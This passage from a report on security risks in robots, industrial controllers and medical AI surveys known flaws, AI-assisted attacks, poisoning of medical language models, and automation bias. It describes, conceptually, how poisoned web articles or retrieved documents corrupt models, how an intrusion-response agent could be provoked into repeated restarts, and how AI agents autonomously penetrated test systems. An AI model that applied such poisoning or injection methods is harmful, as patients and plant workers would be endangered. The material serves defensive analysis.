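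| Mistake | In the Go2 | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit has the same secret | Shared encryption key; fixed factory password | A service robot's phone app contains the private key that is supposed to identify it |
| A control channel accepts commands from anyone | The phone app forwards commands from any other app on the phone | Vision 60 control page |
| The cloud does not check who owns or may control a device | An unclaimed robot goes to the first account that supplies its serial number | G1 key service; Shark certificates |
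| The link is open to eavesdropping or tampering | The app accepts any server's certificate | Vision 60 link; a robot arm's phone app sends commands unencrypted |

Warehouse robots have had the same problem. A November 2025 record on Vulners, a search engine for security flaws, describes Brightpick robots whose control page needed no login, so an unauthorised user could start or stop them and assign them jobs. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10276* describes a robot's safety controller that still had its default password.

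The examples from phone apps come from Li and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the Go2 study. They scanned 507 Android apps that control drones, cleaning robots, wearable devices and other machines, using a program that looks for five kinds of cryptographic mistake. The program reported 12,975 mistakes, an average of about 26 per app, though a small group of apps accounted for a disproportionate share.

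Analysts checked 244 of the findings by hand and confirmed 197, a precision of 80.74%. If that rate held for all the findings, about 10,500 would be real. But the analysts checked only findings relevant to control, and the rate varied from 64% for wearables to 88% for service robots. Even a confirmed finding, such as the use of an obsolete algorithm, may not give an attacker any control over the machine. Li and colleagues did exploit one flaw in a Unitree robot dog. They used the shared key to recover the Wi-Fi password, joined the network and sent movement commands that could make the dog suddenly collapse or stand up. Unitree had acknowledged the flaw and was working on a fix when Li and colleagues published their paper.

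Li and colleagues trace the mistakes to three pressures. Developers leave video and steering commands unencrypted to avoid delay. They build fixed keys into apps because a phone without an internet connection can't use a server to verify a new robot. They also reuse suppliers' old software kits and inherit the mistakes in them. These explanations fit the findings that drone apps often used unencrypted channels and cleaning-robot apps often used outdated algorithms, but the study did not test them by comparing developers who faced these pressures with those who did not. The delay argument is also weaker than it used to be, since modern phone chips have dedicated encryption circuits.

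Mistakes have also recurred within the same product lines. In September 2025 researchers disclosed a flaw in how four Unitree models, including the G1, set up Wi-Fi over Bluetooth, according to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. Laflamme's Bluetooth attack used the G1's Wi-Fi set-up again 11 months later. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) had already reported three flaws in that robot, one of them critical, nine months before the open control page. When a maker fixes each reported error but keeps the design that allowed it, researchers can expect to find related errors.

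### A database of robot flaws

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public catalogue of known flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the first analysis of the catalogue, based on data up to 16 November. Of the 1,134 records assessed, 897 (79.1%) described flaws that an attacker could use over a network or from nearby, and only eight described flaws that required touching the hardware.

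The database has 255 records specific to robots. In 167 of them (65.5%), an attacker could exploit the flaw over a network with no login and no action by the user. Only 127 (49.8%) had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% for AI software. The compilers judged that 81 (31.8%) could seriously affect physical safety.

The security company VicOne helped build the database. According to CTFtime, a calendar of hacking contests, the researchers behind VicOne's laboratory organise the group's hacking village, but VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* calls the group's programme vendor-neutral. VicOne sells protection for robots, so it benefits if people think robots are insecure. That matters little for the 65.5%, because anyone can recount it from the standard codes that published flaws usually carry, which show how an attacker reaches the flaw and whether a login is necessary. The 31.8%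 is the compilers' own assessment, so VicOne's interest matters more there, and they stress that the figure doesn't represent proven attacks.

All these percentages describe published flaws, so they don't measure what share of working robots is vulnerable. Researchers tend to study robots they can afford, and a robot model that attracts attention will have more records than a less secure one that nobody has examined. A record without a confirmed fix may also belong to a robot that its maker has repaired without saying so. Still, it would take a great many unannounced repairs to close the gap between 49.8% and 90%.

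### How AI changes the attacker's costs

Being unusual used to give robots some protection, because an attacker had to understand radio links, embedded computers and the robot's own software before finding a way in. Laflamme (2026), in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, describes how he and another specialist split the cost of a Go2 robot and spent seven days working on it together. They found two flaws that let an attacker run code on the robot, one of them without logging in.

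AI reduces the specialist knowledge an attacker needs. IOActive (2026), a security consultancy, describes a March 2026 study it contributed to with Alias Robotics. Alias Robotics' AI agent, CAI, had access to consumer robots and knew their product names, but had no documentation or earlier research to work from. It compromised the robots in all three of the study's cases. IOActive's contributor, who had studied robots nine years earlier, concluded that specialist knowledge was no longer a barrier. Both companies sell security services, and three successes with consumer products are weak evidence that CAI could compromise a well-protected industrial robot.

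Someone may find a flaw without looking for one. Fortune (2026) reports that Sammy Azdoufal, a DJI vacuum owner, used an AI coding assistant and found that he could reach nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. DJI's cloud, like Shark's, did not check which devices a user was allowed to control. DJI repaired the flaw within weeks.

An attack for profit makes sense if p × G > C, where p is the chance of success, G the gain and C the cost. Suppose a blackmailer who tries to disable a small warehouse's robots has a one-half chance of getting $10,000, so p × G is $5,000. If finding a flaw takes a specialist 300 hours at $100 an hour, C is $30,000 and the attack isn't worthwhile. If an AI agent does most of the work, leaving ten hours of supervision and $500 of computing, C falls to $1,500. The robots are now worth attacking, even though they are no less secure than before. Uncommon robots lose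 the most protection, because few people would have spent 300 hours looking for their flaws.

Manufacturers can use the same tools before attackers do. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Anthropic's Claude models, given some software and no hints, found 11 of 21 known historical errors. Finding errors faster helps a manufacturer only if it can also repair its robots faster, which has been harder.

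### Attacks on industrial controllers

All the findings about robots so far in this section come from researchers, most of whom worked on machines they had bought or had permission to test. In industrial plants, attackers are already at work. Plants run on operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that control physical processes such as water treatment or a production line. These include programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that read sensors and switch machinery on and off.

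In August 2026 the NSA, CISA and other agencies warned that attackers were using AI to target Siemens PLCs in critical sectors of the US economy (Kovacs, 2026, *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors*). This is the strongest evidence here that AI-assisted attacks on machinery are happening outside the laboratory, but it is evidence only of attempts, which may fail or end with stolen data rather than physical harm.

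A programmable logic controller (PLC) follows its program, so anyone who can change the program or the values it uses can open a valve or start a pump, often without any deception. This could happen even if an AI model advising the plant's operators gave correct advice throughout.

The consultancy Booz Allen tested how far AI agents could get on their own in an isolated operational technology (OT) laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the agents met every objective in all eight scenarios. They navigated industrial systems they had not seen before, tried other approaches when blocked, and moved physical equipment. In one case, an agent went from a compromised computer at the edge of the network to the control network in just over 16 minutes.

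An agent that fast would reach the control network well within OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a serious alert. A plant therefore can't rely on someone noticing the intrusion and intervening. It needs barriers that work even if nobody responds, such as a PLC that accepts a new program only when someone on site has turned a key.

The attacker started the test already inside the outer defences, and a laboratory cannot reproduce every obstacle in a real plant, so the result is not a success rate for attacks in general. But the attacker succeeded in all eight scenarios, which makes it hard to argue that unfamiliarity with OT will stop AI agents.

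### Why robots stay unpatched

A manufacturer can fix a flaw in its cloud service for every customer at once. SharkNinja's repair and Unitree's ownership check were both fixes of this kind. A flaw in the robot itself remains until someone installs new firmware on each machine, and owners may not know an update exists.

Suppose that each week, 5% of the owners who have not yet updated their robots do so. The share of robots still vulnerable after t weeks is 0.95ᵗ, which is 51% after three months and 26% after six. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the old and new firmware to find what the manufacturer fixed, and AI probably speeds this up.

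Companies have practical reasons to delay updates. A factory has to stop a robot to update it, and new software might change how fast the robot moves or how soon it brakes. In the warehouse example, the harmful update shortened a scanner's protective zone, and a genuine update with a mistake in it could do the same. Someone should therefore repeat the safety tests before people work near the robot again. If that takes a day and the maker issues a patch every month, the company will be tempted to skip some patches.

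The robot's manufacturer cannot make every repair itself. If the error is in a supplier's software kit, the supplier has to correct it first. Secure boot needs support from the robot's chips, so it may be impossible to add to robots already sold.

Manufacturers also delay repairs. According to tokay0, he reported the Shark flaw on 1 March 2026 and SharkNinja acknowledged it on 12 March. On 27 April it told him the report was under review, and on 3 July it promised to give him a completion date by 10 July, which he says it never did. He published on 13 July, and the repair followed a week later, 141 days after his report. The repair was a change of permissions, so technical difficulty is unlikely to explain most of the wait.

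### From report to repaired robot

Researchers commonly give a manufacturer 90 days' notice before they publish a flaw. Under the policy in Alias Robotics' *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, the company tells the manufacturer at once and publishes after 90 days, or sooner if a fix is available. CyberInsider notes that the 90 days had passed when tokay0 went public.

Publishing the flaw at the deadline put Shark owners at risk. For a week anyone could read how the attack worked, and owners could do nothing about permissions in somebody else's cloud except disconnect their vacuums. But 134 days of private discussion had produced no repair, and the timing suggests that publication helped, though SharkNinja may have been about to finish anyway. For machines that can injure people, a researcher could reduce the risk by announcing the flaw and the precautions at the deadline and withholding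 the working details until owners have had time to update.

Unitree handled the G1 better. It closed the gap in its cloud before publication and paid Laflamme $6,700 in rewards, and he praised its quick response. Yet on 28 August The Hacker News could find no confirmed firmware version that fixed the flaws, so owners could not know which version to install. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026), an entry from 24 October, describes another critical flaw in the Go2, with a severity of 9.4 out of 10 and no known exploitation.

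An effective patching process has to continue after the manufacturer has written the patch. The manufacturer needs a public address for reports and someone with the authority to act on them. Laws such as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act are starting to require this. When a patch is ready, the manufacturer should publish the affected and repaired version numbers, say whether the flaw can make the robot move, and sign the update. It should also separate security repairs from changes to the robot's behaviour where possible, so that customers have less to retest.

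With up-to-date bills of materials, the company operating the robots can tell which ones need the update. It can install the patch on one robot in a closed area, check stopping distance and protective zones, and then update the rest in groups. If the tests fail, it may have to go back to the previous version, which rollback protection is designed to prevent. The manufacturer can resolve this conflict by raising the lowest accepted version only after customers have confirmed that the new one works.

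Until a patch arrives, the company can keep the robot on a separate network, change any passwords it can, and switch off Bluetooth or remote control if the job doesn't need them. For the Vision 60, which had no reported fix, an operator could also keep people out of the robot's reach whenever an outsider might be able to join its Wi-Fi.

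## AI that advises operators and clinicians

In a control room or a hospital, an AI model often only displays a forecast, a warning or a recommended dose, and a person decides how to act on it. An attacker who wants to cause harm through the model has to get a wrong output past that person. How well this safeguard works depends on whether the person can tell a wrong output from a right one and has time to check.

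### Where the advice appears

Engineers often describe an industrial network with the Purdue model, which numbers the layers from sensors and motors (0) up to the company's business systems (4 and 5). *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA wrote with Australia's cyber agency and seven others, sorts uses of AI by these layers. The harms in the last column are illustrations and do not come from the agencies.

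| Layer | Examples of AI use | How a wrong output could cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0: sensors and actuators | Supply data for training models | One altered reading misleads every model that uses it |
| 1: local controllers, such as PLCs | Small models detect anomalies or balance loads | A controller misses a fault |
| 2: supervision of one process | Models warn of early signs of equipment trouble | An operator stops a healthy cooling pump |
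| 3: supervision of a whole site | Models forecast maintenance and recommend actions | An operator enters a dangerous setting or postpones a repair |
| 4–5: business networks | Language models and agents improve work processes and analyse plant data | An engineer changes a procedure because of an invented fact |

There may not always be a person deciding whether to act on the AI's advice. Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, writes in the World Economic Forum's *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026) that companies are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, and that some are exploring agents for battery, solar and wind farms. He adds that pressure from boards and investors is reducing the time for testing. Dragos sells monitoring for such plants, so he has a commercial interest in the warning.

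In medicine, models read X-rays and CT scans, draft clinical notes and suggest diagnoses. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues write in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (2026) that most of these systems undergo little security evaluation.

### From a wrong output to a wrong dose

Suppose a waterworks uses a model to recommend the chlorine dose. Each litre of water uses up 1.5 milligrams of chlorine during treatment, and the operators want 0.5 milligrams left over to kill germs in the pipes, so the right dose is 2.0 milligrams per litre. A sensor measures the leftover chlorine, and the model subtracts that amount from the dose to calculate how much the water uses up.

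An attacker now adds 0.4 to every sensor reading. The sensor shows 0.9 instead of 0.5, so the model calculates that the water uses up only 1.1 milligrams and recommends a dose of 1.6. The true leftover falls to 0.1, but the screen shows the target of 0.5. An operator who checks the recommendation against the screen will find nothing wrong. A hand test of a water sample would reveal the problem because it does not rely on the altered sensor.

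A model can also go wrong with no attacker involved. Model drift is a loss of accuracy that occurs when new data differ from the training data. If a factory replaces a pump with one that vibrates more, a fault detector trained on the old pump may raise false alarms. If the new pump vibrates less, the vibration from a worn bearing may still fall within the old pump's normal range, and the detector will miss the fault. A model that analyzes medical images can lose accuracy in the same way when a hospital buys a new scanner.

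Drift can help an attacker because, as Abtahi and colleagues point out, poisoning can resemble an ordinary shift in the data and so escape scrutiny. The usual remedy for drift is to retrain the model on recent data, which gives anyone who can alter those data another chance to poison it. CISA and its partners recommend regularly updating the model with new plant data and testing each update in simulation before it goes into use. This testing keeps attackers from exploiting the updates, provided the test data come from a source they have not reached.

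### The December 2025 principles

The agencies organise their advice around four principles. One is to understand AI, which includes training staff to check a model's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. Another is to consider whether a plant needs AI for a given job, since an established technology may do it with less complexity. If the plant buys AI, the owner should require suppliers to disclose where their products contain it and to let the operator switch it off.

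The remaining principles concern governance and oversight. Companies should decide who answers for the AI system, test it away from the working plant first, and set thresholds below which the plant returns to non-AI control. They should also monitor the system while it runs and plan for its failure.

The agencies list the risks for the plant as a whole, not layer by layer. These include manipulated data and models, poor data quality, drift, outputs that nobody can explain, false alarms, and operators losing the skill to run equipment without AI. The agencies also say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because the models can invent plausible but false information.

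They write that "ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." They advise companies to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and warn that where AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice. When an AI-enabled process fails, they want it to revert to ordinary automation or manual control, and they want emergency procedures to explain how to bypass the model.

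They also prefer designs in which the plant sends data to the model but the model has no standing connection back to the plant. An intruder who took over a model in the cloud then couldn't use it to reach the plant's controllers. This design would not help with the chlorine dose, though, because the harmful number reaches the controllers through the operator.

The guidance is voluntary, and the agencies offer no measurements of how much it reduces harm. It relies on operators as a safeguard, but it also lists their over-reliance on AI and loss of skills among the risks. Its value therefore depends partly on how well people check AI advice in practice.

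### An agent that restarts a live process

In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026), researchers in Stockholm, trained an agent to respond to intruders without waiting for an operator. They first built a software replica of a small plant with three supervisory computers, two PLCs and two water tanks, then attacked it repeatedly and recorded 14 days of network traffic.

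Every 30 seconds, the agent receives six counts of data packets passing between parts of the network. It cannot observe the intruder directly, so it uses the counts to estimate how far an intrusion has progressed. It can then do nothing, reset one supervisory computer, restart one tank's process, or reset everything at once. A reset reboots the machine and changes its address and passwords, which shuts the intruder out but can interrupt the plant's operation.

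The agent learned by trying to keep its penalty points low. It receives 10 points for each interval in which a tank process is corrupted and 3 for each restart. Le and Stadler compared the agent with a simpler rule that restarts a process when its expected penalty exceeds a threshold based on the restart penalty. If the threshold is 3, the rule restarts a process when the estimated probability that an attacker has corrupted it is above 30%, since 30% of 10 is 3. That makes sense when a restart does much less harm than an attack, but it also means that false evidence need not be very convincing to trigger a restart.

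The best version of the agent performed almost as well as one that could see everything the intruder did. However, Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that this version relies on a model of how the attacker behaves. The three simulated attackers all tried to reach the tanks and tamper with them, and none tried to manipulate the agent.

An attacker who controlled the six counts could replay normal counts during a real intrusion to make the agent do nothing. The attacker could also supply counts typical of an attack, which might make the agent restart healthy processes again and again. This second attack may not require access to the counts, because anyone with a foothold in the office network can send packets that resemble a scan. The agent's restarts would cause the disruption, so the attacker would never have to reach a PLC.

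Repeated restarts would probably be a nuisance with two water tanks, but they could be a hazard with a reactor that needs constant cooling. A full reset would also give the PLCs new addresses, and the operators' screens can't reconnect until the screens receive those addresses, so operators might lose sight of the process just as it stopped. These outcomes are inferred from the design and haven't been tested. They resemble the attack that the planning program found in the simulated chemical plant, where the prescribed response to a fault helped the attacker. Le and Stadler acknowledge that their work does not yet consider operational safety, and they plan to add safety constraints on an industrial test bed. One obvious constraint to try would be a minimum time between restarts.

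### Poisoned medical knowledge

The best-known experiment in poisoning medical training data, by Alber, Yang and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US health agency, describes it as a simulated attack on a popular training dataset. The dataset, the Pile, is a huge collection of text that includes medical literature. According to TechSpot, the team used GPT-3.5 to write medical misinformation, then substituted it for 0.5% or 1% of the information on a medical topic in versions of the Pile. Models trained on those versions also produced more harmful content on medical topics the team had not targeted.

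The team then tested a smaller amount of false training data. Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* quotes the team's finding that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. The misinformation consisted of 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate.

A rise of 4.8% is modest. If it is relative to a model trained on clean data, 1,000 harmful answers would become 1,048. TechSpot reports a different measure, that over 7% of the model's answers at this dose contained incorrect information, but the poison did not cause all of those errors, because models trained on clean data also make mistakes. More worryingly, NYU Langone, the hospital system where the research took place, reports that the usual medical benchmarks did not distinguish the poisoned models from sound ones,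 so a hospital that chose a model by its test scores would have no warning.

An attacker can do this without access to the developer's computers, because the false articles only have to be online when a program collects web pages for training. The team showed that invisible code can hide the articles from human readers. An attacker with access to a finished model can be more precise. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) planted false facts by altering 1.1% of a model's weights, without reducing its performance on other tasks.

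The New York team also built a defence that checks a model's statements against a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation, so about 81 in every 1,000 harmful statements would still reach the clinician.

Checking a model's facts may also be the wrong way to predict how it will affect decisions. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight language models on false statements about capital cities. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8–100% of cases. The researchers then ran a game in which a fixed rule used the models' yes-or-no answers to pick a capital from eight cards. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on true statements.

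The opposite mismatch also occurred. In a test that used the smallest model and fewer false statements, 63 decisions switched from the true capital to the false one, and 26 of those involved facts the model still got right when asked directly. The game is very different from medicine, and the models are small by current standards. But if the pattern holds for medical models, a quiz could exaggerate the danger or miss it, so a hospital would have to test the treatment decisions themselves.

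### Images, records and reference documents

For medical images, Abtahi and colleagues reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can be enough to compromise a medical AI system, typically with attack success rates of at least 60%. They also concluded that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the data. Bühler and Schutera did not settle which matters more for robots.

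Abtahi and colleagues' main illustration is a hypothetical insider who adds 250 altered images to a training set of a million (0.025%). The model then misses early lung cancers in certain groups of patients. Nobody suspects an attack for years because the errors look like familiar inequalities in health care. The eight attack scenarios they analyse are also hypothetical, and their estimate that detection would commonly take six to 12 months is a projection. In one scenario, actors make fake hospital visits so that an AI note-taker fills the records with false histories. Abtahi and colleagues have low confidence in that scenario and know of no precedent.

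They also write that privacy law can make poisoning campaigns harder to detect. Detecting one may require comparing records across many patients and hospitals, which the law restricts for good reasons.

Many medical models also look up documents before they answer, and an attacker can poison those documents instead of the training data. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes an attack on a collection of medical images and text that works even when the attacker doesn't know what the clinician will ask. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, an article from August 2026, argues that for such tools, prompt injection through a retrieved web page or clinical note is often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data. That seems right, since a planted document can affect answers the same day, before any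 new model is trained on poisoned data.

### How often people catch the error

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice and discount contrary evidence. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which clinicians follow wrong advice despite having contradictory information, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the AI did not prompt them to.

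*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured errors of commission. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
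|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong. The experiment can't show how often this happens in hospitals, because the AI was simulated and was wrong far more often than a useful product would be. But the set-up resembles a backdoor attack in one respect, because a model with a backdoor also gives good advice until the trigger appears, which gives users good reason to trust it.

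*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them much more likely to decide correctly, and wrong advice made them less accurate than people were without AI. People also defer to AI more when its output is hard to check. Showing the model's reasons does not reliably help and can increase trust in a wrong answer.

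Some evidence suggests that doctors do not just copy a chatbot's advice. In a randomised trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and there was no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. But the trial did not measure whether the doctors would have noticed dangerous advice.

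Doctors can also rely on AI too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Physicians with a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without one. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. A hospital that only tells its staff to be more sceptical could therefore lose some of the benefit of AI without gaining much protection.

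These experiments support a human check as one layer of protection, but not as the only one. It might be better for clinicians to record their own judgement before seeing the AI's suggestion, and to refer any disagreement with it to a colleague. This would take up some of the time the AI was supposed to save. The experiments all involved health professionals, and control room operators may do better or worse. Operators can compare the advice with other instruments, but an attacker may have altered those as well.

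### False alarms and lack of time

CISA and its partners warn that false alarms add to operators' mental load and can lead to further mistakes. They advise companies to compare the number of false alarms with how often real faults occur.

Suppose a model monitors 2,000 machines, and one day two of them are developing a fault. The model detects 95% of real faults and raises a false alarm for 1% of healthy machines. On average, the operator gets 1.9 real alarms and 20 false ones, so only about 9% of the alarms are real. If each alarm takes 20 minutes to check, checking all 22 takes just over seven hours of an eight-hour shift.

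If an attacker disturbs some of the sensors and the false alarm rate rises to 3%, the operator gets about 62 alarms but has time to check only 24. If the operator can't tell in advance which are real, a real warning has about a 39% chance of being checked. The model still detects as many faults as before, but most of its warnings go unchecked. Over time, operators may stop checking at all.

This arithmetic shows how overload could defeat a careful operator, but it is not a measurement. The mammography experiment did not test alarm load or time pressure. The 50 physicians in the other trial had an hour for up to six cases and spent about nine minutes on each, which is a long time in a control room when pressure is rising in a vessel. The human check is therefore least tested under heavy alarm load and time pressure, when a plant would most need it.

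### Running the plant by hand

If operators no longer trust the model, they need another way to run the plant. In November 2026 the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company, published a survey of 696 industrial security practitioners. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that only 15% of them said their critical processes could fully sustain safe production by hand for more than 48 hours without the central control system. Another 34% said they could partially do so, and 40% did not know.

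Forty-eight hours is a modest standard compared with how long ransomware outages can last. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 31% of the ransomware incidents in its survey stopped a facility or system for eight to 30 days and 11% for one to three months, so more than two in five lasted over a week.

SANS surveyed senior executives separately and asked what would happen to operations if attackers fully compromised the company's office IT. All who answered expected production to continue: 38% indefinitely on isolated control systems, and 62% for a time on manual controls. Hinton cautions that the two groups answered different questions and that SANS does not say how many executives replied. Seven security vendors sponsored the survey. The executives' confidence does not seem to come from practice, since only 58% said that their incident exercises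 must include the plant managers and frontline operators who would have to run the plant by hand.

A plant that loses only its AI model may still have ordinary automation, which CISA and its partners accept as a fallback, so the survey's 15% figure does not measure how many plants could cope without AI. The figure matters when an attacker has also reached the control system, or when nobody can tell whether one has. Operators then have to rely on gauges and hand valves, and on people who remember how to use them. In the survey, 68% said losing one or two key people would delay their response or put it at severe risk. If AI takes over more of the routine work, fewer people will get practice running the plant by hand.

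Rehearsal is the obvious remedy, though the evidence is indirect. Of the organisations that test their plans at least once a year and include control systems in their recovery planning, 46% expect to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. Zorz points out that both figures are self-assessments, and well-run companies may simply do more testing. A plant could get better evidence by running a shift without the AI model, then one without the central control system, and recording what went wrong. A hospital could have its radiologists read some scans unaided and compare their accuracy from year to year.

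## Injuries and damage on record

Outside laboratories, cyberattacks have damaged equipment and AI errors have injured people. But as of early December 2026, there is no confirmed public case of an attack on an AI-controlled machine injuring anyone.

### An attack on a plant's safety controllers

In June 2017 the emergency shutdown system at an industrial plant in the Middle East shut the plant down. The controllers in such a system are separate from those that run the process, and they only stop it when, for instance, the pressure gets too high. Staff blamed a mechanical glitch. In August more of the safety systems tripped and the plant stopped again. The owners then called in investigators, who found malicious software, according to a press article shared on the InfoSec News mailing list.

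Engineers call the software TRITON or TRISIS, after Triconex, the brand of controller it attacked. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) explains that it let an intruder replace the controllers' logic, the rules for when they stop the process. Dragos found that the software did not exploit an inherent vulnerability in the product. Schneider Electric, which makes the controllers, later said that the intruders had used a flaw in older firmware and that the plant had left a key switch in the position that allows reprogramming.

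The attack involved no AI. New logic could have kept the plant running when it should have stopped, but the attackers apparently made a mistake that caused two safety systems to shut the process down. Dark Reading's *Industrial Safety Systems in the Bullseye* (2018) reports that investigators found no tool for causing physical damage, so the known physical effect was lost production.

The safety function worked only because the attackers' mistake triggered it. With better code, they could have disabled it unnoticed and then made the equipment malfunction.

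### Overheated freezers

One night in October 2026, attackers switched refrigerators and freezers at about 700 French supermarkets to defrost. Some units reached 50°C, shops threw out fresh and frozen food, and several reported fires, according to *'Of extreme gravity'* (Canelakes, 2026). On 2 November, attackers shut down or reprogrammed equipment at at least 115 supermarkets in seven other countries.

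The French attack centred on controllers from the Danish company Danfoss. In March 2025 Danfoss had warned that an intruder could get past the login on one series, and fixes were available by August. But the company said that most of the affected equipment was too old to receive updates, and that the systems attacked in the Netherlands were on an insecure network and still had default passwords.

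The controllers carried out the commands they received, so nobody had to deceive a model. In the worst-affected shops, no safety function stopped the heating in time.

The safeguards at the French national blood service worked when attackers reached cold rooms at three of its sites through a contractor during the November wave. *Cyberattacks sabotage French blood banks after supermarkets hit* (James, 2026) cites a French weekly's report that the attackers changed a temperature setting from about −30°C to 110°C. A cooling unit with that setting would never switch on. A technician noticed the temperatures rising overnight, and staff regained control of some equipment, took the rest out of use and moved its contents elsewhere. *French blood service hit by Europe-wide cyberattacks on refrigeration* (Martin, 2026) reports that the service lost no blood products. The attackers had changed the target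 temperature but evidently not the readings that set off the alarm, whereas in the chlorine example the sensor gave false values.

No injury from these attacks on cooling systems is known, but they could have caused one. US agencies warned on 5 November that forcing units to heat and defrost continuously can create "equipment hazards", according to Matishak (2026), in *Harden cooling systems now, feds warn critical infrastructure operators amid attacks*. The agencies also listed fire and harm to people who eat badly stored food.

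Cyberattacks on Western utilities, factories and food companies have burst pipes, spoiled food and started fires, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in Meduza's *Russia-linked hackers are exploiting poorly secured industrial systems* (2026). A third of industrial organisations in the SANS Institute's latest survey reported an operational technology (OT) incident, after the largest one-year rise SANS has recorded (Muncaster, *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*, 2026). These incidents may not have damaged equipment.

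### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and then dragged her along the road. Koopman (2024) reconstructed the events in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* from two reports that Cruise had commissioned.

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Pedestrian | Taxi |
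|---|---|---|
| −7.7 | Crosses the taxi's lane against the signal | Predicts she will be clear in time and keeps accelerating |
| −4.7 | Stops in the next lane, blocked by oncoming traffic | Has not considered that the Nissan might hit her, though their predicted paths suggest it |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h | Continues at 28 km/h |
| −0.78 | Enters the taxi's lane 6.6 metres ahead | Speeds up slightly |
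| −0.25 | Is about two metres ahead | Sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 30 km/h | Classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 1.8 | Lies under the taxi | Stops, then moves off again a twentieth of a second later |
| 5.8 | Her legs make a wheel slip | Enters a degraded mode and starts to slow down |
| 8.8 | Remains trapped | Stops, having dragged her about six metres |

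The taxi could have avoided hitting her. To stop from speed v within distance d, a car needs a deceleration of v²/2d. When she entered its lane, the taxi was 6.6 metres away and travelling at 8.2 metres per second, so it needed to slow at about 5.1 metres per second squared, roughly half the acceleration of gravity. An ordinary car can brake that hard on a dry road. The required deceleration was somewhat higher because brakes take a moment to respond, but Exponent, the engineering firm that investigated for Cruise, allowed for that delay and concluded that immediate braking would have prevented contact.

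The dragging resulted from a wrong decision after the collision. The taxi's body partly hid the pedestrian from its laser sensors, which contributed to the false classification. The software then began to pull over, although any movement was dangerous with someone under the car. Cruise had intended this manoeuvre to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that makes another crash less likely.

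A different safeguard limited the harm. The software detected a slipping wheel and stopped the taxi, though it never recognised that a person was trapped. Without that response, the taxi could have dragged her up to 30 metres. Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, but the taxi was already moving, so a human check could have worked only if the taxi had waited for permission.

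Exponent found no failure of hardware or software. Koopman attributes such accidents to functional insufficiencies, meaning the system works as built but cannot handle the situation. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, after an incident in which nobody had attacked the taxi. The department wrote in its order that the taxi's manoeuvre "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury", according to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) filed with another state regulator.

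### Other injuries without an attacker

Driver-assistance systems have injured people too, even with someone at the wheel. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes an investigation by the US road safety regulator that found many crashes in which the system handed control to the driver less than a second before impact. The design relied on the driver as a safeguard but gave them too little time to take over.

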